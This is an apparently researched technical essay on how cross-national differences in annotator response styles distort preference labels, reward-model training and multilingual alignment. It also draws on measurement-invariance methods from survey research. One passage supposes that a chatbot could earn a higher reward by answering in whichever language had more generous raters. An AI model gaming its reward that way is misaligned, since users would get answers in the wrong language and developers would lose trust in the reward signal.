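| Treatment of ties | Reference group | Group that calls ties readily |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| Count half a vote each | 0.94 | 0.73 |

The same group looks more decisive than the reference group under one treatment and less decisive under the other. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) found the same shrinkage from half votes in simulations and noted that a model of how people choose "no preference" could remove it.

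When ties are fairly rare, the way they are handled may not matter much. Cattelan analysed the choices of 303 Viennese students between six universities, where about 11% of the answers expressed no preference. London's lead over Stockholm was 0.982 when a tie counted as half a vote for each university, and 0.998 when the model treated ties as a separate outcome.

Chen and colleagues tested both tie models in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. Adding tied pairs made translations and summaries worse with the ordinary method, but not with the versions that included a tie model. However, the researchers chose the tied pairs using automatic scores, and ties from people who call them out of habit might be less useful.

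### Which answer comes first

If annotators favour the first answer, showing the two answers in random order prevents either one from benefiting on average, but the habit still makes annotators look less decisive. Suppose answer A is better by 1 on the log-odds scale and coming first adds b = 0.5. Annotators then choose A 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second, for an average of 72%. A Bradley–Terry model that ignored position would estimate the gap as 0.94 instead of 1. If b were 1, the estimate would be 0.80.

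Including b in the model avoids this, but only if the order varies. If one model's answer always came first, it would be impossible to separate its quality from the benefit of its position. *DIAL* (2026) makes the general point that whether a position effect can be estimated depends on the design of the comparisons.

A position preference also affects ties. In the graded model with b = 0.5 and a = 1, ties are most likely when the first answer is worse by 0.5, because its position makes up the difference. Arnaudo and colleagues describe the same effect in an extension of Davidson's model from 1977.

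People seem to have little position preference on average. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which used 27,734 English conversations with the answers in random order, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. One AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60% of the time. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average label was within 0.05 of zero for general, science and multilingual prompts, on a scale from −3 to 3. For coding prompts it was −0.13, a slight lean towards the first answer. That is more than chance would explain in 8,857 pairs, but Wang and colleagues note that such a lean can also arise if some models appear more often in one position. Countries could still differ, because a preference for the first answer in one country could cancel a preference for the second in another when the results are averaged.

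### Weak preferences or hesitant answers?

With only two options, the model reduces to

P(A chosen) = σ(a·d + b).

Suppose annotators have no position preference, and those in one country choose A 73% of the time while those in another choose it 62%. The second group may think A is better by the same amount as the first group does (d = 1) but answer less decisively (a = 0.5). Or it may answer as decisively as the first group (a = 1) but think A is better by only half as much (d = 0.5). In both cases a·d is 0.5 and the predicted share is 62%.

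No set of binary choices can separate the two explanations, because halving every reward gap d and doubling a leaves every probability the same. Researchers can still compare reward gaps within a group, since the ratio of two gaps doesn't depend on a. So pairwise labels can show that a country's annotators care more about accuracy than about politeness, but not that they care more about both than another country's annotators do.

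Graded labels solve a different problem. They can separate a habit of mild wording from a small a·d, because wording alone doesn't affect how often people agree on the better answer. In principle, this could help explain the milder labels in the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference. If those annotators merely avoided strong words, they should have agreed on the better answer as often as the others did. If their pairs were closer in quality, they should have agreed less often. (The filter would have to come off first, since it removes strong disagreements and keeps mild ones.)

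But graded labels still can't separate a from d. They could if "much better" began at the same difference in quality in every country, because a less decisive group's κ values would then all be closer to zero by the same factor. That would assume the countries don't differ in response style, which is what is in question.

### The same pairs three days later

Pairwise choices are also less stable than they look in a dataset. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), an October study of how chatbots use personal information, 87 people used a five-option scale like the one above to compare pairs of answers to their own past questions. One answer in each pair drew on the person's stored memories and the other did not. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

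| First label | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68% |

The other 32% may include changes to "about the same" as well as reversals, since both count as mismatches. If we ignore ties and assume that a person picks one side of a given pair with a fixed probability p, two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68% then gives p of roughly 0.8, which in a Bradley–Terry model is a reward gap of about 1.4. The gap would be about 1.7 for "much better" and 0.9 for "slightly better", so the stronger label seems to carry more information. But with 75 comparisons from ten people, chance could easily explain the difference between the two labels.

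The researchers considered the milder labels too inconsistent and built their reward model only on "much better" pairs, which left 291 of 821 judgments. That is reasonable if everyone means the same thing by "much better". If some people avoid the phrase, their preferences mostly disappear from the data.

When 70% of a country's annotators choose A over B, single choices can't show whether 70% reliably prefer A and 30% reliably prefer B, or whether everyone wavers. Repeating the comparison with the same annotators would distinguish these cases. It wouldn't show whether the wavering comes from a weak preference or from indecisive answering, because a·d is the same each time.

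### Ties and position by country

No published AI research seems to compare countries on tie rates, position preference or use of the "much better" option. Sensory testing and market research, which also rely on paired choices, may well have such comparisons.

The closest evidence comes from *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,205 comparisons in seven languages. Annotators chose A, B or a tie on each of five criteria. The table shows how often they chose a tie on three of those criteria.

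| Language | Overall quality | Naturalness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2.0% | 2.5% | 46.0% |
| French | 4.9% | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| Spanish | 5.8% | 12.8% | 98.8% |
| Norwegian | 10.9% | 24.7% | 69.0% |
| English | 13.8% | 46.5% | 85.7% |
| Yoruba | 16.5% | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Urdu | 33.5% | 41.0% | 43.5% |

These differences are huge, but they are probably weak evidence of national habits. Hindi and Urdu are closely related, and annotators in both judged answers from the same five AI models to the same 20 translated prompts, yet they called 4 ties on overall quality in one language and 67 in the other. The French annotators had one of the lowest tie rates on overall quality and by far the highest on naturalness, so they don't seem generally inclined to call ties. Only 15 annotators covered the seven languages between them, so one person's reading of "natural" could determine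 much of a language's result. All 11 who answered a survey counted English among their native languages, so the Norwegian labels, for example, may not come from people who grew up in Norway.

Excluding ties, annotators preferred A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. They may have favored A because of its position, or better models may have appeared more often as A.

Any comparison between countries would also have to use the same pairs of answers, because ties depend heavily on the pair. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked at votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models, but 21.1% for closely matched ones. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), also using Arena votes, found that two versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes, against 35% for unrelated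 models. When people picked a winner between two versions, their votes were more one-sided than Bradley–Terry predicts, as if the gap between the versions' scores were 37% larger. If one country's annotators happened to see many such pairs, they would seem both more willing to call ties and more decisive when they picked a winner.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a suitable design. It surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among the same four answers to each prompt, translated into local languages. If the order of the answers varied, those choices could show whether position preference differs by country. The survey can't show how people use ties or "much better", because they could only pick a favourite.

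## How response style in the labels changes the reward model

Suppose half the annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the other half prefer B. Training with the plain Bradley–Terry loss gives both answers the same reward. Now suppose the people who prefer A tend to say "much better", while those who prefer B tend to say "slightly better". The plain loss doesn't use those words, so the rewards stay equal. A loss that does use them will give A a higher reward, by an amount that depends on the loss's formula.

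### Two ways to use "much better"

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues gave "slightly better", "better" and "much better" the strengths 1, 2 and 3. They then multiplied the loss for each pair by its strength, m:

scaled loss = −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

One "much better" label therefore counts as much as three "slightly better" labels. Suppose half of annotators prefer A and all use strength 3, while the other half prefer B and all use strength 1. Write g for the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The total loss is then proportional to −3 log σ(g) − log σ(−g). It is lowest when 3(1 − σ(g)) = σ(g), so σ(g) = 3/4 and g = ln 3, or about 1.10. The reward model would score A as if 75% of people preferred it, when only 50% do.

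*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an earlier family of chat models, put the strength inside the formula instead, as a margin:

margin loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

The chosen answer now has to lead by well over m before the loss becomes small. If A's supporters have margin m₁ and B's have margin m₂, the total loss is −log σ(g − m₁) − log σ(−g − m₂). This is smallest when m₁ − g = g + m₂, so g = (m₁ − m₂)/2. Meta tried two sets of margins. The larger set used 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better", which would give a gap of 1 in this example. The smaller set used 1 and 1/3, which would give a gap of 1/3.

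The gaps of 1.10 and 1 are nearly the same, but the two losses give minorities very different influence over the reward. The table shows how large the emphatic group must be for its favourite answer to get the higher reward.

| Loss | Share of annotators needed |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | More than 50% |
| Margin (3 against 1) | More than 43% |
| Scaled (3 against 1) | More than 25% |

Suppose a share p of annotators say A is much better and the rest say B is slightly better. Under the scaled loss, A's reward minus B's is then ln(3p / (1 − p)). If 30% favor A and 70% favor B, A still ends up ahead by 0.25.

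In HelpSteer2-Preference, this conflict can occur between similar pairs but not within one pair. "Much better" for one answer and "slightly better" for the other are four points apart on its scale, so the filter won't keep both labels. But suppose one group strongly prefers formal answers to friendly ones on some prompts, while another group mildly prefers friendly answers to formal ones on other prompts. Unless something in the text indicates which group is judging, the reward model has to learn one reward for formality, and the stronger labels will affect that reward more.

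Clear definitions should limit the effect of response style. Wang and colleagues told annotators to choose "much better" if one answer was correct and the other wasn't, and "slightly better" only if the answers were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. Habit therefore has less room to affect labels on factual questions than on readability and formatting, where annotators had to decide for themselves whether a difference was minor or major.

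### When the groups agree

Habits of wording do less harm when groups have the same tastes. Two of the groups in the earlier table of graded labels both thought A was better by 1 and picked it equally often, but one of them said "much better" more readily. If developers drop the ties and count "much better" as 3 and "slightly better" as 1, a reward model trained on each group alone would learn these gaps:

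| Loss | Reference group | Group that says "much better" readily |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Scaled | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Margin | 2.97 | 3.63 |

With the scaled loss, a habit of readily saying "much better" hardly changes the rewards, because people with this habit also say it when they pick B. The margin loss spreads the rewards further apart for both groups, and more for the emphatic one. *Llama 2* reports a similar effect in Meta's reward model, where margins pushed scores towards the extremes, and warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change.

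Using preference strength in training helps only modestly. Meta's reward model matched human preferences in 62.5% of comparisons without a margin, 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the margin loss did no better than the plain loss on RewardBench, and only the scaled loss improved the score, by 1.2 points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss also makes training more robust to mistakes, because annotators make more of them when the preference is slight. That is a good argument if "slightly better" expresses doubt, but if people in some country use the phrase to express a firm opinion, the loss gives less weight to sound judgments.

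Most developers avoid the issue by reducing graded labels to "chosen" and "rejected", which Lambert reports is the most common practice. Lambert also reports that Meta removed the margin term from the reward model's loss for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

### Ratings give an offset and a slope

Reward models trained on ratings pick up more of the raters' habits, because the squared-error loss moves each reward towards the average rating for answers of that kind. If a group of raters gives an answer of quality q a rating of about c + s·q, the reward for such answers also ends up near that value. The offset c raises or lowers every reward, and the slope s determines how much the reward rises as answers improve.

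Take the four raters from the earlier example of answers X and Y, and imagine that each is typical of the annotators for a different language. Assume also that quality follows the same bell curve in every language, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Fitting a straight line to each rater's ratings gives these rewards:

| Typical rater | Offset | Slope | Answers with a reward above 3.5 |
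|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3.00 | 0.96 | 30% |
| Extreme | 3.00 | 1.34 | 35% |
| Acquiescent | 3.48 | 0.94 | 49% |
| Midpoint | 3.00 | 0.52 | 17% |

Acquiescence mostly offsets the reward model's scores by about half a point. Midpoint responding nearly halves the slope, so the scores for good and bad answers in the affected language are closer together than they should be.

The reward model can learn a separate line for each group only if the text indicates which group rated it. The language of the text identifies the group almost perfectly. If people in five countries all rate English answers to the same mix of prompts, the text doesn't indicate the rater's country, and the model learns a blend of the five lines. But if the acquiescent country rated most of the cooking questions, the model would learn that country's offset as a higher score for cooking answers.

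Pairwise labels can't create an offset for a language, because adding 5 to the reward of every Korean answer leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The overall level of a Bradley–Terry reward therefore means very little. Wang and colleagues' best model, whose last training stage used pairs, gave RewardBench answers rewards from −33.5 to about 2.7, and an answer with a reward of −15 was as likely to be preferred as rejected.

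Pairwise labels can still change the slope, because indecisive annotators produce smaller reward gaps.

### What the offset and slope do in training

Whether any of these effects change the chatbot depends on how developers use the reward. The table is for prompts whose answers are all in the same language.

| Use of the reward | Offset | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to one prompt | Cancels | Cancels |
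| Subtracting the average reward of the other answers to the prompt | Cancels | Matters |
| Standardising rewards within the prompt | Cancels | Nearly cancels |
| Weighing the reward against a KL penalty | Cancels | Matters |
| Applying one cut-off to all languages | Matters | Matters |
| Comparing average rewards between languages | Matters | Usually matters |

Picking the best of several answers is the safest use of a reward model, because an offset or a positive slope in the rewards can't change which answer scores highest. Meta did this for *Llama 2* by sampling several answers to each prompt and training on the one with the highest reward.

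Reinforcement learning also requires each answer's advantage, which is how much better the answer is than expected. Wang and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt and subtracted the average reward of the other three from each answer's reward. If the rewards are 4, 3, 3 and 2, the best answer's advantage is 4 − 8/3, or 1.33. Adding half a point to all four rewards doesn't change the advantages. Halving the differences between the rewards reduces the best answer's advantage to 0.67, so that prompt has half as much influence on the chatbot.

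Another common method, group relative policy optimisation, removes the slope too. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The same four rewards give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 for any offset and almost any positive slope. The formula adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so the slope doesn't cancel exactly. But the division also magnifies the reward model's errors. In a language with a flat reward, errors make up more of the difference between answers, so standardising can't fully restore what compressed ratings lost.

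The KL penalty grows as the chatbot moves away from the original language model, and a number called β sets its strength. Developers use the penalty to keep training from exploiting quirks in the reward. With the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). Suppose two answers start out equally likely, one is better by 1 on the quality scale, and β is 0.5. The trained chatbot would choose the better answer 87% of the time in the reference language, 94% in the extreme language and 74% in the midpoint language. Halving the slope has the same effect as doubling β, so people who avoid the end points of the scale would get a chatbot that has learned less from their ratings.

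Those percentages show the direction of the effect but not its likely size, because real training runs stop well short of the ideal solution and often use a much smaller β, such as the 0.01 and 0.005 Meta used. Meta also whitened the rewards, rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, to balance them against the penalty. Whitening a batch that mixes several languages applies the same correction to every reward, so the differences between languages remain.

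Absolute cut-offs are the most exposed to response style. Wang and colleagues recommend them only for reward models trained on ratings, whose scores have a stable meaning, but those are also the models that can learn an offset from raters. In the table of slopes and offsets, a cut-off at 3.5 passes nearly three times as many answers in the language with acquiescent raters as in the language whose raters favor the midpoint, although the answers are equally good.

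Meta replaced an answer's helpfulness score with its safety score as the reward whenever the safety score, which runs from 0 to 1, was below 0.15. Suppose a multilingual version of this system added 0.5 to the safety scores for one language before the logistic function converted them to that scale. An answer that should have scored 0.10 would then score 0.155, which is above the cut-off, so its helpfulness score would remain the reward.

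An offset can matter even within a single prompt if the chatbot may answer in more than one language. If a user asks a question in Korean, the chatbot could get a higher reward by answering in whichever language had the more generous raters. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to penalise answers in the wrong language, which works against this.

### Bradley–Terry training as a vote

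*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when a reward model lacks information that affects the labels, such as who the annotator was, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by its average chance of being preferred to the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

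The reason is fairly simple. When the loss is at its lowest, the number of wins the model predicts for each answer matches the number it actually gets:

Σ σ(r(A) − r(B)) = Σ P(A preferred to B),

where both sums run over every other answer B. (The proof also includes a small penalty on large rewards, which doesn't affect the ranking.) A higher reward means more predicted wins, so the answers with the most wins must get the highest rewards.

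Rewarding answers by their average win rate can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%. B therefore gets the highest reward, even though most annotators prefer A.

Response style mostly doesn't affect the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is equivalent to the average of its percentiles, where each percentile is the answer's position among one person's opinions of all the answers. Acquiescence and extreme responding don't change these percentiles because they don't change anyone's ranking. A reward model trained on ratings averages the ratings themselves, so people who use the end points of the scale have more influence.

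The drawback is that percentiles also remove real differences in how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but a minority badly need the information. To put invented numbers on this, suppose 100 students see one answer that mentions the grant and one that doesn't:

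| Students | With the grant | Without the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 75 students | 3 | 4 |
| 25 students | 5 | 1 |
| Average rating | 3.50 | 3.25 |

A reward model trained on the ratings would favour mentioning the grant. A Bradley–Terry model would score leaving it out 1.10 higher, because 75% of the students prefer that answer. The table would be the same whether the other 25 students need the money or only slightly prefer the first answer and habitually use the end points. If they need the money, the ratings led to the better result. If they habitually use the end points, the ratings gave their slight preference too much weight.

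Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover people's average utility from comparisons alone. Developers who want to know how strongly people feel have to ask for ratings or graded labels, which also reflect people's response styles.

The Borda result also assumes that everyone gets an equal vote, which real datasets don't guarantee. Suppose the reference group and the group that calls ties readily, both from the earlier table, are equal in size and have opposite tastes. The reward gap should then be 0. But if developers drop the ties, the second group casts fewer votes, and the reference group's favourite leads by 0.13 in reward. The scaled loss can produce a far larger imbalance because it counts each "much better" as three votes.

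### A dataset with milder labels

HelpSteer3-Preference comes closest to a real test of the scaled loss on groups with different response styles. Wang and colleagues trained their Bradley–Terry reward models with this loss, and labels were milder in the multilingual part of the dataset than in the other three parts, which they group together as English. The English parts already had 32,413 pairs, compared with 8,063 multilingual ones, and the scaled loss would tend to increase their influence on the reward models further.

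Wang and colleagues tested the reward models on RM-Bench, a set of English prompts, each with one right and one wrong answer. In the hard pairs, the wrong answer is longer or has more elaborate formatting.

| Training data | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| English parts | 79.9% | 71.1% |
| Multilingual part | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| All four parts | 78.5% | 71.9% |

The combined model did about as badly on the hard pairs as the English one, as we would expect if the English labels dominated its training. But the English labels' four-to-one majority could cause this even without the scaled loss.

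Much of the difference between the English and multilingual models comes from how they score long answers. When the wrong answer was made longer, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The annotators' tastes might explain this gap, but the multilingual answers were also about a third shorter than those in the general part, and a different company supplied the annotators.

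A small experiment could test whether mild wording reduced the multilingual annotators' influence. The researchers could retrain the combined model with the plain loss, or scale the multilingual strengths to the same average as the English ones. If accuracy on the hard pairs then rose towards 80%, mild wording probably had reduced their influence, though the experiment wouldn't show why their wording was mild.

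The differences between the reward models carried over to the chatbots trained with them. Wang and colleagues trained the language model Llama 3.3 70B with each reward model and tested the results on Arena Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts. The original model scored 62.4, the version trained with the multilingual reward model scored 69.8, and the version trained with the English one scored 87.0. The choice of annotators, prompts and languages can matter a great deal, but this comparison can't show how much of the effect came from response style.

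### Reward models in other languages and cultures

Most research on multilingual reward models measures how often they pick the right answer outside English. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested this in 23 languages and found a significant gap between English and the rest. Reward models did better in languages with more available text and when the translations were better. The benchmark is a translation of RewardBench with no new judgments from raters in each country, so it can't show how those raters use a scale.

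Zhang and colleagues built a test called CARB that focuses more on culture and covers ten cultures, each with its own language. The reward model has to pick the best of four answers to each of 8,576 prompts about local knowledge, values, safety and language. Strong AI models wrote the right answers using accurate reference material about the culture, and the wrong answers using material that didn't match. Annotators checked only a sample, so CARB's labels contain very little human response style.

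CARB shows that a reward model's cultural judgment carries over to the chatbot trained with it. Zhang and colleagues trained one language model with each of 17 reward models and tested the resulting models on cultural questions in many languages. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in test results, while their M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%.

Their most relevant experiment comes close to measuring an offset. They kept each prompt in its original language, translated the answers into ten languages and compared the rewards. The rewards changed with the language of the answer, and some reward models favoured English. This preference more likely comes from the underlying language models, which were trained on far more English, or from flaws in the translations. Generous English raters would produce the same pattern, but they probably aren't the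 cause, because reward models of this type are usually trained on pairs of answers in the same language, and such pairs don't show how one language should score against another.

### Reward models for single countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It turned the slider ratings in PRISM into pairs and compared each pair with the ranking from an existing "global" reward model. The method keeps mainly the pairs where the country's annotators disagreed with the global model's ranking, then gives less weight to the strongest disagreements, which are more likely to be errors or outliers.

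The gain from national data depended on the global model used as the starting point. With an older, smaller model from OpenAssistant, average accuracy on the countries' own preferences rose from 58.6% to 62.1% after ordinary training on each country's data, and to 63.4% with the best version of the new method. With the larger Tülu 3 model, it rose only from 62.6% to 62.9% and 63.0%, respectively. National data seems to add much less when the global model is already better.

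Building pairs from one person's ratings removes the effect of most rating habits, but not of indecision. Suppose people in two countries have the same tastes as the global model, but those in the first choose the better answer 73% of the time and those in the second, who are less decisive, only 62%. The method would label 27% of the first country's pairs as country-specific and 38% of the second's. The second country would then look more culturally distinctive, even though tastes in both countries are the same.

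The actual shares of test pairs that disagreed with each global model were:

| Country | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 48% | 48% |
| Chile | 45% | 36% |
| New Zealand | 43% | 38% |
| Australia | 40% | 34% |
| Canada | 40% | 31% |
| Israel | 37% | 37% |
| South Africa | 36% | 37% |

Chile looks almost as distinctive as Mexico in the first column but is about average in the second, so much of what counted as Chilean taste must have been the older model's mistakes. Mexico stands out in both columns, but the data is all in English, so Mexican participants may have been less sure of their choices. Some countries also had little more than 20 participants, and the researchers set aside only 15% of them for testing, which could be three or four people.

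Oh and colleagues are careful about this. They say that their country-specific pairs are defined by disagreement with a model and shouldn't be taken as authentic cultural values, and that some of the disagreement may be annotator error. But they don't test for response style. (Fine-tuning experiments by Ali and colleagues in 2026, covered below with regional differences in ratings, compare the effects of training on different groups' labels.)

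A model could even score better on their second test by learning response style. The test uses GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, and measures how closely the model's rewards for the answer options match the share of a country's respondents who chose each one. In the four countries tested, the match improved from 83.0 to 89.7 out of a perfect 100. If Mexicans choose "strongly agree" more often than Canadians partly out of habit, a Mexican reward model can improve its score by learning to favour "strongly agree", whatever the question is about.

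## Measurement invariance and the comparison of groups

Survey researchers have a standard way to check whether they can fairly compare two groups' answers. They test for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying opinion have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, write the condition as

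P(Y | η, G) = P(Y | η),

where Y is the answer, η is the underlying opinion and G is the group. One of their examples is a questionnaire about whether crying helps. If a man and a woman believe equally strongly that it does, they should be equally likely to choose "extremely true for me".

Researchers can't observe η directly, so they can't find two people who hold the same opinion and compare their answers. Instead, they ask several questions on the same subject and look at how the answers vary together.

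### The factor model and its four levels

Suppose a survey measures trust in chatbots with several statements. The usual model for a person in group g is

x = ν_g + Λ_g·η + ε.

Here x is the person's list of answers and η is their trust. The intercepts ν are the answers we would expect from someone whose trust is 0. The loadings Λ are the amounts by which the answers rise when trust rises by 1, and ε is everything else that affects an answer, such as a misreading. If a statement has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8, someone whose trust is 1 will answer 3.8 on average. For ordinal answers, such as 1 to 5, the equation describes an unobserved response, and thresholds determine which option on the form it corresponds to.

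Researchers distinguish four levels of invariance. Each keeps the requirements of the level above it in the table and adds one.

| Level | What must be equal in all groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements measure which trait | Only the general structure |
| Metric | The loadings | How much trust varies, and how it relates to other traits |
| Scalar | The intercepts (or thresholds) | Average trust, as estimated by the model |
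| Strict | The variance of ε | Plain averages of ordinal ratings |

To test a level of invariance, researchers set the relevant parameters equal across groups and check whether the model fits the data much worse than before. If only a few statements cause the worse fit, researchers often settle for partial invariance, letting the parameters for those statements differ between groups and relying on the rest for the comparison.

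Among 31 articles from 2017 and 2018 that tested ordinal questionnaires this way, Tse and colleagues found that 58% stopped before the last level, strict invariance. Skipping it does no harm when comparing averages of continuous measurements, but unequal variances can distort average ratings because the scale has a top and a bottom. Suppose two groups of annotators rate an answer with a quality of 1 on a five-point scale, using thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The first group's perceptions of the answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second group's with 1.5. The first group's average rating is 4.00 and the second group's is 3.79, because raters who perceive the answer as much better than it is still can't rate it above 5. For an answer with a quality of −1, the averages are 2.00 and 2.21. The less consistent group therefore looks harsher on good answers and kinder to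 bad ones, although both groups use the same thresholds.

In simulations by Tse and colleagues, differences of this kind caused tests to find a nonexistent gap between groups up to 19.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. When a form has only two options, such as "safe" and "unsafe", even the model's estimates of group averages require strict invariance.

### Differential item functioning

A questionnaire can also fail on a single item. Differential item functioning occurs when two groups answer an item differently even after researchers have matched them on their overall level of the trait being measured. For example, where doctors are hard to reach, people may agree with the statement "I would follow a chatbot's advice about my health" more readily than equally trusting people elsewhere. The table shows the expected answer for three levels of trust.

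| Country | Formula | Trust −2 | Trust 0 | Trust 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3 + 0.8η | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Uniform difference | 3.4 + 0.8η | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Non-uniform difference | 3 + 0.4η | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

A uniform difference comes from the intercept and is the same at every level of trust, while a non-uniform difference comes from the loading and changes with the level of trust. In the last row, people with little trust agree more than people with the same level of trust in the reference country, and people with a lot of trust agree less. A comparison of averages could easily miss this because the two differences cancel.

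### The rater as instrument or as object

In a survey, researchers measure the respondent, and the statements are their instrument. When people rate chatbot answers, developers want to measure the quality of the answer, and each rater is an instrument. In the factor model, η is now the quality of the answer, ν is the rater's generosity, and λ is how much the rater's scores rise as quality rises. Invariance means that an answer has the same chance of each rating, whichever country the rater comes from.

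This change is useful in practice because a crossed design can show the same answer to raters from two countries, whereas a respondent can't be placed in both.

Developers may instead want to learn what people in each country prefer. In that case the rater is again what they are measuring, and the chatbot's answers take the place of the survey questions. The same pattern in the data can then have a different meaning:

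| Pattern in one country's ratings | If the aim is to measure quality | If the aim is to learn preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point higher for every answer | Bias | A finding if people like the answers more, bias if they are only generous |
| Higher for formal answers | Bias, if quality should mean the same everywhere | A finding |
| More 1s and 5s | Bias | A finding if people feel more strongly, bias if it is a habit |

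A national taste for formality can lead two countries to rank the same answers differently. No single set of quality values can then fit both rankings, so the model needs a second factor. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest personalising the model if people's values differ, but improving the annotation form if people only interpret a criterion differently.

### Which level each style breaks

In an ordinary survey, extreme responding can violate strict invariance without violating scalar invariance. Suppose one country's thresholds are all half as far from zero as another's. Halving the thresholds produces the same answers as keeping them fixed and doubling the unobserved responses, which means doubling both η and ε. An analyst who assumes equal thresholds will therefore conclude that opinions in that country are twice as spread out. Scalar invariance allows this difference in spread, but strict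 invariance fails because ε has also doubled.

This works neatly only if the thresholds for every statement close in on zero. If they close in on the middle of each statement's own scale, and some statements are easier to agree with than others, the thresholds also shift by different amounts and scalar invariance fails too. The full list for a survey looks like this:

| Habit | What changes | Level that fails |
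|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence, all statements worded the same way | Every intercept rises | Usually none |
| Acquiescence, half the statements reversed | A second factor appears | Configural |
| Extreme responding, towards zero | η and ε both spread out | Strict |
| Extreme responding, towards each statement's middle | Thresholds also shift unevenly | Scalar |
| Midpoint responding | The middle interval widens | Scalar |

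The levels of measurement invariance are simpler to interpret when raters are the instrument and everyone rates the same answers. The spread of quality is then the same for every group, so a difference in scale use cannot be mistaken for a difference in quality. Generosity raises the intercept ν and breaks scalar invariance, while extreme responding raises the loading λ and breaks metric invariance. A reward model can learn these effects from ratings as an offset and a slope, respectively.

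### A shift that passes the test

Acquiescence can pass an invariance test because it looks like a real difference in opinion. Suppose four statements express trust in chatbots and have loadings of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. In one country, people's readiness to agree raises every answer by 0.3. A real increase in trust of 0.39 would raise the four answers by 0.23, 0.27, 0.31 and 0.35. All four are within 0.07 of 0.3, and if the loadings were equal, there would be no mismatch. Researchers would need a very large survey to detect a mismatch this small. Without one, the questionnaire would pass, and they would report that the country trusts chatbots more. Aichholzer (2015), in *Controlling acquiescence bias in measurement invariance tests*, gives this as the reason a questionnaire can seem fully invariant while response style distorts the comparison of groups.

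Reverse-worded statements reveal the shift. If two of the four statements express distrust, such as "Chatbots often mislead people", acquiescence still raises agreement with all four, which a change in trust could not do. People within a country also differ in how readily they agree. This makes answers to opposite statements rise and fall together, so the model must include a second factor to explain the pattern.

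The balanced questionnaire fails the invariance test but gives the more accurate average. Researchers flip the answers to its reversed statements, so acquiescence adds 0.3 to two scores and subtracts 0.3 from the other two, which leaves the average unchanged. When all four statements are worded in the same direction, acquiescence shifts every score by the same amount, so the questionnaire passes the test even though its average is off by 0.3.

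*Does Acquiescence Disagree with Measurement Invariance Testing?* (2023) simulated answers from two groups, only one of which was acquiescent, with no other difference between them that would break invariance. When some of the statements were reversed and acquiescence was strong, even configural invariance failed. Adding a separate acquiescence factor to the model solved the problem. When all the statements were worded in the same direction, acquiescence had no effect on the tests, and a model with the extra factor often could not be estimated.

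Invariance tests can miss differences in acquiescence even when a questionnaire includes reversed statements. Aichholzer used two balanced personality questionnaires, answered by 3,118 Germans and 5,427 Americans, to compare people with different levels of education. Less educated people tend to acquiesce more, so adding an acquiescence factor should have improved the questionnaires' invariance. It made little difference, and Aichholzer concluded that invariance tests are not suitable for detecting differences in acquiescence. Perhaps the educational groups differed less in acquiescence than the groups in the simulation, where only strong acquiescence caused failures.

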